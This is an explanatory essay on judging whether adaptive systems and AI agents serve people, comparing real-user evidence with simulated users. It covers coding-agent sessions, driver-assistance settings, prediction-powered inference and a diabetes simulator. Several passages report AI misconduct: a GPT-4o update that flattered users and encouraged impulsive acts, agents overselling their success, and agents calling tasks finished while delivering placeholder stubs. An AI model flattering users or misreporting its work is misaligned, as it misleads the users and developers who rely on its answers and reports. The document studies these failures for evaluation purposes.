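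For *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions in which software developers worked with AI coding agents on their own projects. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, people corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of their prompts. Yet when a language model rated the success of all the sessions, it gave 87.5% of them at least 50 points out of 100. Many of the corrections were probably a normal part of the work, so counting each one as a failed session would underestimate the agents.

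Interruptions are also hard to interpret. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let Claude Code work longer without approving each step, but interrupt it more often during complex tasks. These users may be better at noticing when something is going wrong.

People can approve an agent's actions by reflex. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans it presents. In the *SWE-chat* sessions, people kept 65.0% of the agent's code when it wrote virtually all of the code, compared with 55.9% when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues say this could mean better code or less checking. The code written almost entirely by agents introduced about three times as many security flaws per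 line, which suggests less checking, though developers may also have used agents differently on different projects.

A user who says nothing may not have noticed a problem. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) describes conversations in which the AI's answer is wrong but the user seems satisfied and may even thank it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) also warns that people may regain control only after an agent has taken a consequential action, so not overriding the agent doesn't show that they agreed to the action.

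People who give up can disappear from the data altogether. The average success rating in *SWE-chat* was 73.2. If a share *a* of all sessions went unrecorded because users abandoned them, and each deserved a zero, then:

true average = (1 − a) × 73.2

The average would be 65.9 if 10% of sessions were missing and 51.2 if 30% were. A product's average rating can also rise because dissatisfied customers leave, even if nobody becomes happier with the product. If 70 customers rate it 8 and 30 rate it 3, the average is 6.5. After the 30 leave, the average is 8.

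### Driver-assistance features that owners switch off

Lane-departure systems warn drivers who drift out of their lane, and many also steer the car back. Researchers have good records of whether owners keep these systems on, though the systems don't learn a driver's preferences the way a Nest thermostat does.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research institute, sent observers to dealerships around Washington, DC, to check the settings of cars that owners had brought in for service. In 2016, 51% of 938 vehicles had the lane departure system on, while 99% had blind-spot monitoring on, according to The Day's *Drivers often turn off lane departure systems out of irritation* (2017). Cox, Reagan and Cicchino repeated the check with 2,384 vehicles in 2023 and found that 87% had the lane system on (*Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*,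 2024).

Some of that increase comes from the choice of cars. About 60% of the vehicles in 2023 were Mazdas or Volvos. Mazda owners kept the system on in 99% of cases, and Volvo owners in 93%. If all six makes had counted equally, the figure would have been about 77%. Still, among the four makes that appeared in both studies, use of systems that steer the car back rose or stayed high.

Owners who switch off warnings mostly do so because they find them annoying. WTOP's *Study* (2017) reports that some complain of false alerts where lane markings are unclear, or of alerts when they leave a lane on purpose. Many manufacturers have since replaced the beep with a vibrating steering wheel.

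They have also made the systems harder to turn off. The lane system was on in 93% of cars that controlled it through a settings menu and 81% of those with a button. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* quotes a description of the new designs as "a little harder to turn off and a lot less annoying". Either change can raise the share of cars with the system on, but making it harder to turn off doesn't make it more pleasant to drive with.

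Default settings can also make a feature look less popular than it is. In an earlier survey, over 60% of drivers said they would be open to keeping an audible speed warning on, but Cox and colleagues found it turned on in only 14% of the 763 cars that offered one. Only 2% of Mazdas had it on, compared with 16 of the 19 Hyundais and Kias, and on at least one Mazda model the warning was off from the factory. Many Mazda owners may never have heard the warning, so the low rate of use does not necessarily mean that drivers dislike it.

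Asking owners avoids some of these problems but relies on them to know their settings and report them accurately. IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* describes an online survey of nearly 3,500 Subaru owners, 87% of whom said they kept an attention-monitoring feature turned on for most or all of their drives.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ratings from real users can also lead a company to release a worse product. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

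OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, OpenAI scores the model's answers on several measures, such as correctness and safety, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

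Before the release, OpenAI had three sources of evidence about the model's behavior:

- Tests on stored questions generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release specifically measured sycophancy.
- In a small live experiment, known as an A/B test, the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI looks at ratings, side-by-side choices and usage in these tests.
- Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behavior felt slightly off.

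OpenAI sided with the users and released the update on April 24 and 25. By Sunday, April 27, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test used real people with their own wishes, so unrealistic users don't explain why it missed the fault. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer at that moment, and participants in Kirk and colleagues' blind comparisons also rated flattering replies higher. OpenAI published no figures from its tests, so outsiders can't tell whether a larger or longer experiment with the same measures would have caught the fault.

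OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, invite volunteers to try some models early, and let concerns about behavior block a release even when A/B tests look good. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

### What people choose and what they endorse

People sometimes choose things they later wish they hadn't. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host may refill it while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably have been right, but in both cases the host sees only an empty bowl.

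Their model divides a person using an online platform into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's wishes as the person's real preferences. It uses four numbers:

- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item draws the impulsive self on to the next one, whatever the reflective self wants.
- v is the average value of an item while the reflective self is still interested. After that, items are worth nothing.
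- W is the value of what the person could have done instead of looking at an item.

The average session length and the average benefit to the person are then:

length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the items the person wants, and the second covers those they look at after they would rather have stopped. If the benefit would be negative, the reflective self stays away, so both numbers are zero. With v = 2 and W = 1, for example:

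| Content | q | p | Items per session | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Harder to stop | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Even harder to stop | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

A company that saw sessions grow from 10 items to about 20 couldn't tell from their length whether it had doubled the benefit to users or removed most of it. If it then made the content slightly harder to stop using, its users would suddenly quit. The platform in this model aims only to make people happy, so it can make this mistake even when profit doesn't conflict with users' interests.

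The model doesn't show how often engagement and benefit diverge in practice. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, investigated this with 806 American Twitter users. Twitter based its ranking on predictions of what each person would react to. In February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets this ranking would have shown each participant, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then judged both sets in mixed order.

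| Measure | Ranked tweets compared with newest tweets, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |

Twitter's own experiments found that its ranking made people spend more time on the site. For political tweets, that extra time was a poor indicator of what people said they wanted. But people slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, so their engagement partly reflected what they wanted.

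Asking people directly has drawbacks too. Milli and colleagues simulated a timeline from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking, mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The pool contained only about 20 tweets per person, and people might have welcomed civil tweets from opponents if there had been more of them. A quick survey answer may also differ from what someone would endorse after more thought.

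### Personal agents in 2026

Personal AI agents act through their users' own accounts, so they have more opportunities than a thermostat to learn or misjudge what someone wants. OpenAI's Dot and Meta's Muse can read emails and calendar events, according to *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026).

But an inbox doesn't contain people's unwritten preferences. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), participants who asked an agent to buy something like toothpaste often named a brand only after they saw the agent going against their preference. An agent could avoid this by asking first, but Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns in the *SWE-chat* sessions.

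In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 73,093 Reddit posts and comments from the end of January to late April 2026 about using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer. They used a language model to identify what each writer cared about most and whether the writer had got it.

| Posts | Share in which the writer got what they cared about |
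|---|---|
| All | 54.6% |
| About the user's goals and freedom while the agent acts | 77.3% |
| About whether the agent is dependable | 46.9% |
| About what the agent's work consumes and costs | 35.3% |

One user discovered that they were paying for 48 automatic checks a day to see whether anything was scheduled. Others found that tasks reported as finished were not always complete. One said that free models would "quietly ship you a stub and move on", delivering a placeholder instead of the completed work.

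After repeated failures, people often kept using the agent but lowered their expectations or gave it less ambitious tasks. In a company's records, they would look like loyal customers whose success rate was improving. The posts can't show how many people quit, because those who had stopped using OpenClaw had less reason to write about it.

The 54.6% isn't a success rate either, because people may post mainly when they are delighted or stuck, and one person can post many times. OpenClaw completed 42% of the fixed errands it was given in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), and it failed some of the others because it lacked the tools they required. Neither figure shows how often the agent does what its owners want at home.

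Researchers still use predefined preferences to test whether these agents learn. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) presents a way for agents to learn from conversations and tests it on users simulated by language models. One simulated user is a student who wants homework that doesn't look AI-written and asks for a revision whenever an answer contains features such as bold text or numbered lists. A real student might just delete the bold text, and the agent would get no complaint to learn from.

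### Rare events, long periods and missing comparisons

Large collections of records can reveal behavior too rare to show up in a small study. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the Transluce Docent Team, which found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of *SWE-chat* sessions. At that rate, a study of 20 sessions would probably contain no such case, while 18,000 sessions would contain about 320.

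Records also show how use changes over time. Within eight months, the share of *SWE-chat* sessions in which agents wrote nearly all the code rose from under 20% to over 50%. A simulated developer based on typical behavior in February would no longer have matched typical behavior by autumn.

The causes of such changes are harder to identify. Claude Code's longest periods of independent work have become longer, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* lists several possible reasons: users may have come to trust the agent or given it more ambitious tasks, and the product was improving. Each of these would raise total usage, so a rise in usage would not show which was responsible.

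To separate such causes, researchers need a comparison group. Partial automation, which continuously helps keep a car in position on the road, usually comes with separate features such as automatic emergency braking. If these cars crash less often, the emergency braking may be the reason. Researchers therefore compared Nissan, BMW and Mini models with and without partial automation and found no additional safety benefit from it, according to Edmunds' *IIHS finds automation does little to make your car safer*.

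However, drivers weren't randomly assigned to cars. If people who bought the automated versions drove more on dangerous roads, for example, the comparison could have hidden a real benefit.

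## How to judge whether an adaptive system works for people

A developer who wants to know whether an adaptive system works for people can take five steps, each usually more expensive than the one before:

1. State the claim precisely.
2. Choose the least costly evidence that could prove it wrong.
3. Test the system on simulated users who differ in how they behave as well as in what they want.
4. Have people do a random sample of the same tasks.
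5. Run a field experiment if mistakes could do serious harm, or if the system and its users are likely to change each other.

A design that fails an early step never reaches the expensive ones. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) describe a similar order for research on human behavior, in which researchers try many possible studies on simulated participants and run only the most promising ones with people. They consider simulation alone useful for exploring ideas but unsuitable for confirming them.

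### The claim and what could refute it

The claim that a car learns what its passengers like could mean several things, which need different evidence:

| Claim | Example | Least costly evidence that could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic ability | The car can learn fixed weights from accurate complaints | Scripted users |
| Level | 90% of passengers accept the car's route | About 20 people |
| Ranking | Passengers do better with design A than with design B | Simulated users with realistic faults, then people who try both |
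| Individual benefit | Most passengers do better than with one setting for everyone | People who judge both versions by their own preferences, more than once |

It takes fewer people to refute a claim than to confirm it. If 90% of passengers accepted the route, six or more of 20 people would refuse it only about 1% of the time, so six refusals are strong evidence against the claim. But even if all 20 accepted it, the true share could still be as low as about 86%.

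Simulated users are an especially poor way to confirm that one design is better than another. Hullman and colleagues describe a comparison with 156 published studies in psychology and management, in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But depending on the model, they also produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant with people. A test that uses language models as users may therefore show a clear difference between two designs that people would find equally good.

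### Simulated users with different faults

In the two-road example, system B began to outperform system A when just under 5% of the feedback was wrong. A developer who finds a threshold like this knows to measure how often real people's feedback is wrong. Passengers could ride on both roads and say which they prefer, and the developer could count how often their earlier complaints contradicted that preference. If A still outperforms B under every plausible fault, the developer can spend the human testing budget on something else.

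The developer should also vary how often simulated users stay silent, whether their preference weights change, and which language model plays them. An average over all users would hide the cases in which the ranking flips, so the developer should report results separately for each kind of user.

*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) recommends stopping when the simulator's estimated bias is at least as large as the smallest effect worth detecting, because no number of simulated runs will then make the result reliable. When ranking two designs, the relevant bias is the error in the estimated difference between them.

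### A matched human subset

The developer then gives people a random sample of the tasks that the simulated users did, with the same version of the system and the same measure of success. Random selection matters because, as Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Sim2Val*, real-world test data often contain too many interesting or dangerous situations, which would distort an estimate of average performance.

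Several people should do each task so that the developer can compare the simulator's calibration error with the differences between people, as Zhou and colleagues did in the τ-bench study. The developer should also record each task's human and simulated results together, because the method for combining them depends on how often they agree.

### Three comparisons that every user study needs

A study of an adaptive system should compare it with three simpler alternatives:

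- **No adaptation.** The same system runs with learning switched off. The route study lacked this comparison.
- **One good fixed setting.** Everyone gets the setting that works best on average. The developer should choose it using other people's data, because a setting chosen to suit the participants themselves would look too good.
- **Simply asking.** Users answer a few questions or move a slider, and the system follows their answers.

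Suppose 60% of passengers accept the car's route without adaptation, 72% with the best fixed setting, 76% after answering three questions and 77% when the car learns from complaints. In this invented example, learning raises acceptance by 17 percentage points compared with no adaptation but by only one point compared with asking questions, so the choice of comparison matters a lot. A company might still prefer learning if passengers' tastes change often, but it would need evidence that they do.

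Asking people what they want isn't always enough, since the Californian households kept overriding thermostat schedules they had programmed themselves. In the route study, though, a short questionnaire would have worked nearly as well as learning.

Participants should try the versions in random order and without labels. The developer should give every version the same maps, voice and response speed, so that only the method of fitting the system to the user differs.

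### Burden, badly served users and change over time

An adaptive system can satisfy people but require a lot of work from them. Zhou and colleagues asked participants to rate the number of questions the agent asked and how much effort it took to answer them. Developers can also count corrections and overrides, and measure the time people spend, including the time it takes to undo mistakes. If two cars satisfy the same number of passengers, the one that needed fewer complaints to do so is better.

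Averages can also hide people whom the system serves badly. If learning raises satisfaction by 5 points for eight people and lowers it by 15 for two others, the average still rises by one point. The developer should report results for the worst-served tenth of users and the number of people who did worse than with the fixed setting. Since people don't always agree with their own earlier ratings, each person needs to judge both versions several times before a low score counts as a real loss.

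To measure change over time, the developer can keep a randomly chosen group on the fixed setting for the whole study. Novelty should then affect both groups. Anyone who stops using the system should still count in their original group, or the average will improve as unhappy people leave. The developer can also ask both groups about their preferences at the beginning and the end. If preferences move further in the adaptive group, the system may be changing what people want.

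### When a field experiment is necessary

A field experiment is most justified when the system and its users keep reacting to each other. For example, a thermostat changes its schedule after an override, the household reacts to the new schedule, and the thermostat learns from that reaction. A single session can't show the long-term result. A matched human subset may be enough for a feature that people use once, such as choosing favourite artists when signing up for a music service, if the developer only wants to know whether sign-up goes smoothly.

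Field evidence is also needed when the stakes are high, but testing a dangerous system in the field would put people at risk. Developers of automated insulin delivery dealt with this by testing in stages. According to *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*, simulations cover rare but potentially harmful events, such as lost sensor data or a meal the patient didn't announce. Tests under controlled conditions come before tests at home, where everyday life adds further problems.

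### Combining many simulated runs with a few human ones

A developer with 100 human results and 1,000 simulated ones shouldn't simply pool them, because the simulator's errors would dominate the average. Prediction-powered inference uses tasks that both people and the simulator have done to correct for these errors:

estimate = H + λ × (S_new − S_shared)

H is people's success rate on the shared tasks, S_shared is the simulator's success rate on the same tasks, and S_new is its success rate on new tasks. The weight λ determines how much the simulated results count.

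Here is an invented example with 100 shared tasks:

| | People succeed | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator succeeds | 56 | 18 | 74 |
| Simulator fails | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The simulator then tries 1,000 new tasks from the same source and succeeds on 75%. That is one point higher than on the shared tasks, which suggests that the shared tasks were slightly harder than usual. The simple correction sets λ to 1 and adds the whole point:

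62% + 1 × (75% − 74%) = 63%

This estimate is no more precise than the human results alone, and about as precise as one from 96 human runs. The simulator and people disagreed on 24 tasks, and subtracting the simulator's results also adds its chance successes and failures to the estimate.

*PPI++* (2023) shows how to choose a better weight. If n is the number of shared tasks and N the number of new simulated ones, the best weight is:

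λ = covariance / ((1 + n/N) × simulator's variance)

The covariance measures how much more often people and the simulator succeed on the same tasks than they would by chance. In the example:

covariance = 0.56 − 0.62 × 0.74 = 0.1012

simulator's variance = 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.1924

λ = 0.1012 / (1.1 × 0.1924) ≈ 0.48

The estimate is therefore 62% + 0.48 × 1%, or about 62.5%. The variance formula that Luo and colleagues prove also shows how many human runs would give the same precision:

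equivalent human runs = n / (1 − r²N/(n + N))

Here r is the correlation between human and simulated results on the shared tasks:

r = 0.1012 / √(0.2356 × 0.1924) ≈ 0.475

The 0.2356 is the variance of the human results (0.62 × 0.38). With n = 100 and N = 1,000, the formula gives about 126.

A thousand simulated runs therefore add only as much precision as 26 human runs would. They narrow the 95% margin of error from about 9.5 points to 8.5. Someone who used only the new simulated runs would report 75% with a margin of 2.7 points, a much narrower range that lies entirely above the corrected one.

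The value of the simulated runs depends heavily on r:

| Correlation r | Equivalent human runs with 1,000 simulated runs | With unlimited simulated runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 104 | 104 |
| 0.475 | 126 | 129 |
| 0.7 | 180 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 379 | 526 |

In the example, even an unlimited number of simulated runs would add only as much information as testing 29 more people. To gain more than that, the developer would need a simulator that better predicts which tasks people fail.

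The formula doesn't include the simulator's average error. This simulator is 12 points too optimistic but still helps because it tends to succeed on the same tasks as people. A simulator that succeeded on 62 tasks would have the right average, but if people had succeeded on only 38 of those, r would be about zero and its runs would add nothing.

The calculation requires the new tasks to come from the same source as the shared ones, so running the same 100 tasks ten more times doesn't count. *PPI++* proves that the best weight never makes the estimate less precise than human results alone, but only for large samples. The result is also an average, so it doesn't show how well the system works for the worst-served users.

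To rank two designs, a developer can apply the same method to the difference between their results on each task. The correlation may then be much lower. Some tasks are hard with any design, and a simulator that predicts which ones can correlate well with human results without predicting which design people would do better with.

### Results from robot evaluation

Robotics researchers have begun to use these methods because real trials take time and someone has to reset the scene for each one. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, report that most studies use only about 20 to 40 real trials. They tested robot arms that pick up toy kitchen items and other small objects, and recreated the objects and scene in a simulator.

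One control program had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the researchers tested it on other objects. Its real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 objects tested both ways and 700 more in simulation, the method reduced the number of real trials needed for the same precision by over 25%. For a more general program, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%.

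These savings are smaller than the formula above would give. Badithela and colleagues used a version of the simple correction, and their margins of error are wider because they are valid even for small samples.

To keep the pairs comparable, they started the real and simulated robots from matching positions with the same random seed. They also averaged 20 simulated attempts from slightly different positions, because a single attempt can succeed or fail by luck. Developers could similarly run each simulated user several times on every task.

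The general program was worse at picking up objects from one of the four starting positions, both in reality and in simulation. When the researchers left that position out, the correlation fell from 0.59 to about −0.05 and the simulation no longer saved any trials. The simulator showed that this position was harder but could not predict the smaller differences that remained.

Luo and colleagues had better results with self-driving cars. In their study, 138 paired drives and 781 additional simulated ones measured the distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections as precisely as 807 real drives. The correlation was above 0.9, probably because the simulator reconstructed recorded drives in detail and ran the same driving software, but nobody can reconstruct a passenger's wishes from a recording in this way.

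In their test of a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07, so 400 extra simulated runs made almost no difference. The researchers then used some of the paired runs to train a program that predicts real results from simulated ones, which raised the correlation to 0.62. They write that they would have needed 38% more real tests to get the same precision without simulation. That figure seems to leave out the 50 real tests used for training, and the variances they report imply only about 6% more.

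Developers often have simulated runs and real records from different tasks. *X4Val* (2026) extends the method to such cases by training a neural network to predict the real results.

These experiments measure what a machine does, and people are harder to predict. In one study that Hullman and colleagues describe, researchers combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The combined data were at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions, which by the formula above corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. With gains this small, researchers who have collected enough human data to correct a simulator would often be just as happy using the human data alone, a possibility that Hullman and colleagues raise.

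### How a diabetes simulator earned limited trust

Regulators sometimes accept tests on simulated people as evidence. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to control their blood sugar, and an artificial pancreas gives it automatically. A sensor measures glucose, a program decides how much insulin to give, and a pump delivers it. Researchers at the University of Virginia and the University of Padova built a simulator to test such programs.

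In January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted computer simulation as a substitute for animal trials. Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues (2009) report in *In Silico Preclinical Trials* that three months later, the agency allowed a human trial of an artificial pancreas solely on the basis of simulated tests. But they call simulation "only a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials".

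The simulator has 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Earlier simulators mostly predicted averages, but these patients differ in weight, insulin needs and how strongly insulin affects them, over the range found in real people with the disease. The team checked the simulator in three ways:

- It reproduced how much the effect of insulin varies among children and adults with type 1 diabetes.
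- It reproduced glucose readings from children in clinical trials.
- It reproduced readings from adults whose blood sugar researchers had deliberately lowered.

The simulator also includes equipment faults, such as delays and random errors in the sensor's readings. These errors affect an artificial pancreas much as wrong complaints affect a learning car. Kovatchev and colleagues expected the simulated errors to be larger than those in supervised hospital trials, which would make the simulated test stricter.

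The FDA's acceptance of the simulator was narrow. According to Kovatchev (2019), it covers how the body uses glucose and insulin, how the sensor performs, and how insulin reaches the body from under the skin. The simulator also replaced a fairly weak test, the small animal trial. Kovatchev and colleagues argue that 300 varied virtual patients probably represent the differences between people better than such a trial does. Cobelli (2022), in *The FDA Accepted Uva/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, presents a sequence in which simulation replaces animal trials and clinical trials still follow.

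Despite this acceptance, the first version dangerously underestimated how often or how severely blood sugar falls too low, and the team revised it in 2013, as *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* reports. Early versions also simulated the same response to a meal at any time of day. Kovatchev and colleagues acknowledged in 2009 that they lacked the data to model daily variation. The 2017 version added this variation, according to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*.

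A developer of adaptive systems could aim for a simulator that can be trusted to a similarly limited extent. If well tested, it might replace trials on the developer's own colleagues, who represent customers about as poorly as laboratory animals represent patients, but studies with real users would still follow.

### Why preferences are harder to simulate than blood sugar

A person's choices and ratings can point to different preference weights, so researchers can't check those weights against a measurement the way they can check a glucose simulator against blood samples.

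Doctors also broadly agree on what an artificial pancreas should achieve. Kovatchev and colleagues use a target range of 70 to 180 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood. There is no such range for how much a passenger should care about scenery. A system that talks to people may also change what they care about, whereas an insulin pump can't persuade a patient that a higher blood sugar level is better.

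Even in diabetes, researchers had to model patients' behavior separately. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors* describes a model that adds patients' decisions to the simulator, including when they check their glucose and how they respond. Modeling these decisions is closer to simulating the user of a thermostat, and it isn't among the three items in the FDA's acceptance.

*Validation of the UVA Simulation Replay Methodology Using Clinical Data* notes that diabetes simulators often reproduce only a limited range of behaviors, and instead builds a simulation from each person's own records. The researchers used data from a trial in which the same people tried two kinds of automated insulin delivery. They built each virtual patient from that person's records with one kind, simulated the other, and reproduced the trial's results.

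Developers of adaptive systems could copy this test. For example, they could build a simulated user from a household's records with one thermostat, predict how often the household would override a different one, and then install that one to check. An accurate prediction would justify trusting the simulator's forecasts of overrides for similar thermostats, but it wouldn't show that the household was comfortable.

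### Is human testing too slow and expensive?

The usual objection to human studies is that they cost too much. Xuan and colleagues write that laboratory studies and small real-world trials are expensive and hard to organise, which limits the number and variety of participants and the length of the study. Recording people's daily lives also raises privacy concerns. Simulation avoids most of these problems and is fast. According to *Diabetes Technology*, the diabetes simulator can simulate a 24-hour day in under two seconds.

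A small human test can be cheap for software, though. At the prices Dou and colleagues paid, 100 human conversations with an assistant cost roughly $530 to $650, not counting the researchers' time, and 100 simulated ones cost about $10.

At the same prices, the 1,100 simulated runs in the invented example would cost $110 and add as much precision as 26 more people, who would cost between $139 and $169, so the simulation saves a little money. The developer could do better by stopping after 300 new runs, which add as much precision as 20 more people for a total of $40. Simulation saves far more when each real trial needs a car, a road and a safety driver.

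How many people a study needs depends mostly on the size of the difference the developer wants to detect. Suppose one design succeeds 70% of the time and the other 50%. With a separate group for each design, the developer would need about 180 people in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the second design succeeds 65% of the time instead, the total rises to about 2,740. At $6 per person, the cost goes from about $1,100 to more than $16,000. Having everyone try both designs usually reduces these numbers.

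Developers can also choose their real trials more carefully. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) tests ways to estimate a robot's performance with only 100 real trials. Its software chooses which combinations of camera angle, table height and object position to try, instead of trying them all. A developer could similarly focus human tests on the kinds of user for whom the simulations disagree. The developer would then need to reweight the results to estimate an average for all users.

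User studies are least practical for rare accidents and for effects that take months to appear. No affordable user study will find a fault that affects one ride in 100,000, so developers have to search for such faults mostly in simulation, then release the system gradually and be able to stop the release. No quick test can replace a long study of long-term effects, but a company can start with a few dozen households and expand only if overrides and complaints stay low.

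If the difference between two designs is too small for a developer to detect with the resources available, it probably matters little to the average user. The developer can then pick the design that requires less of users or works better for the users it serves worst.
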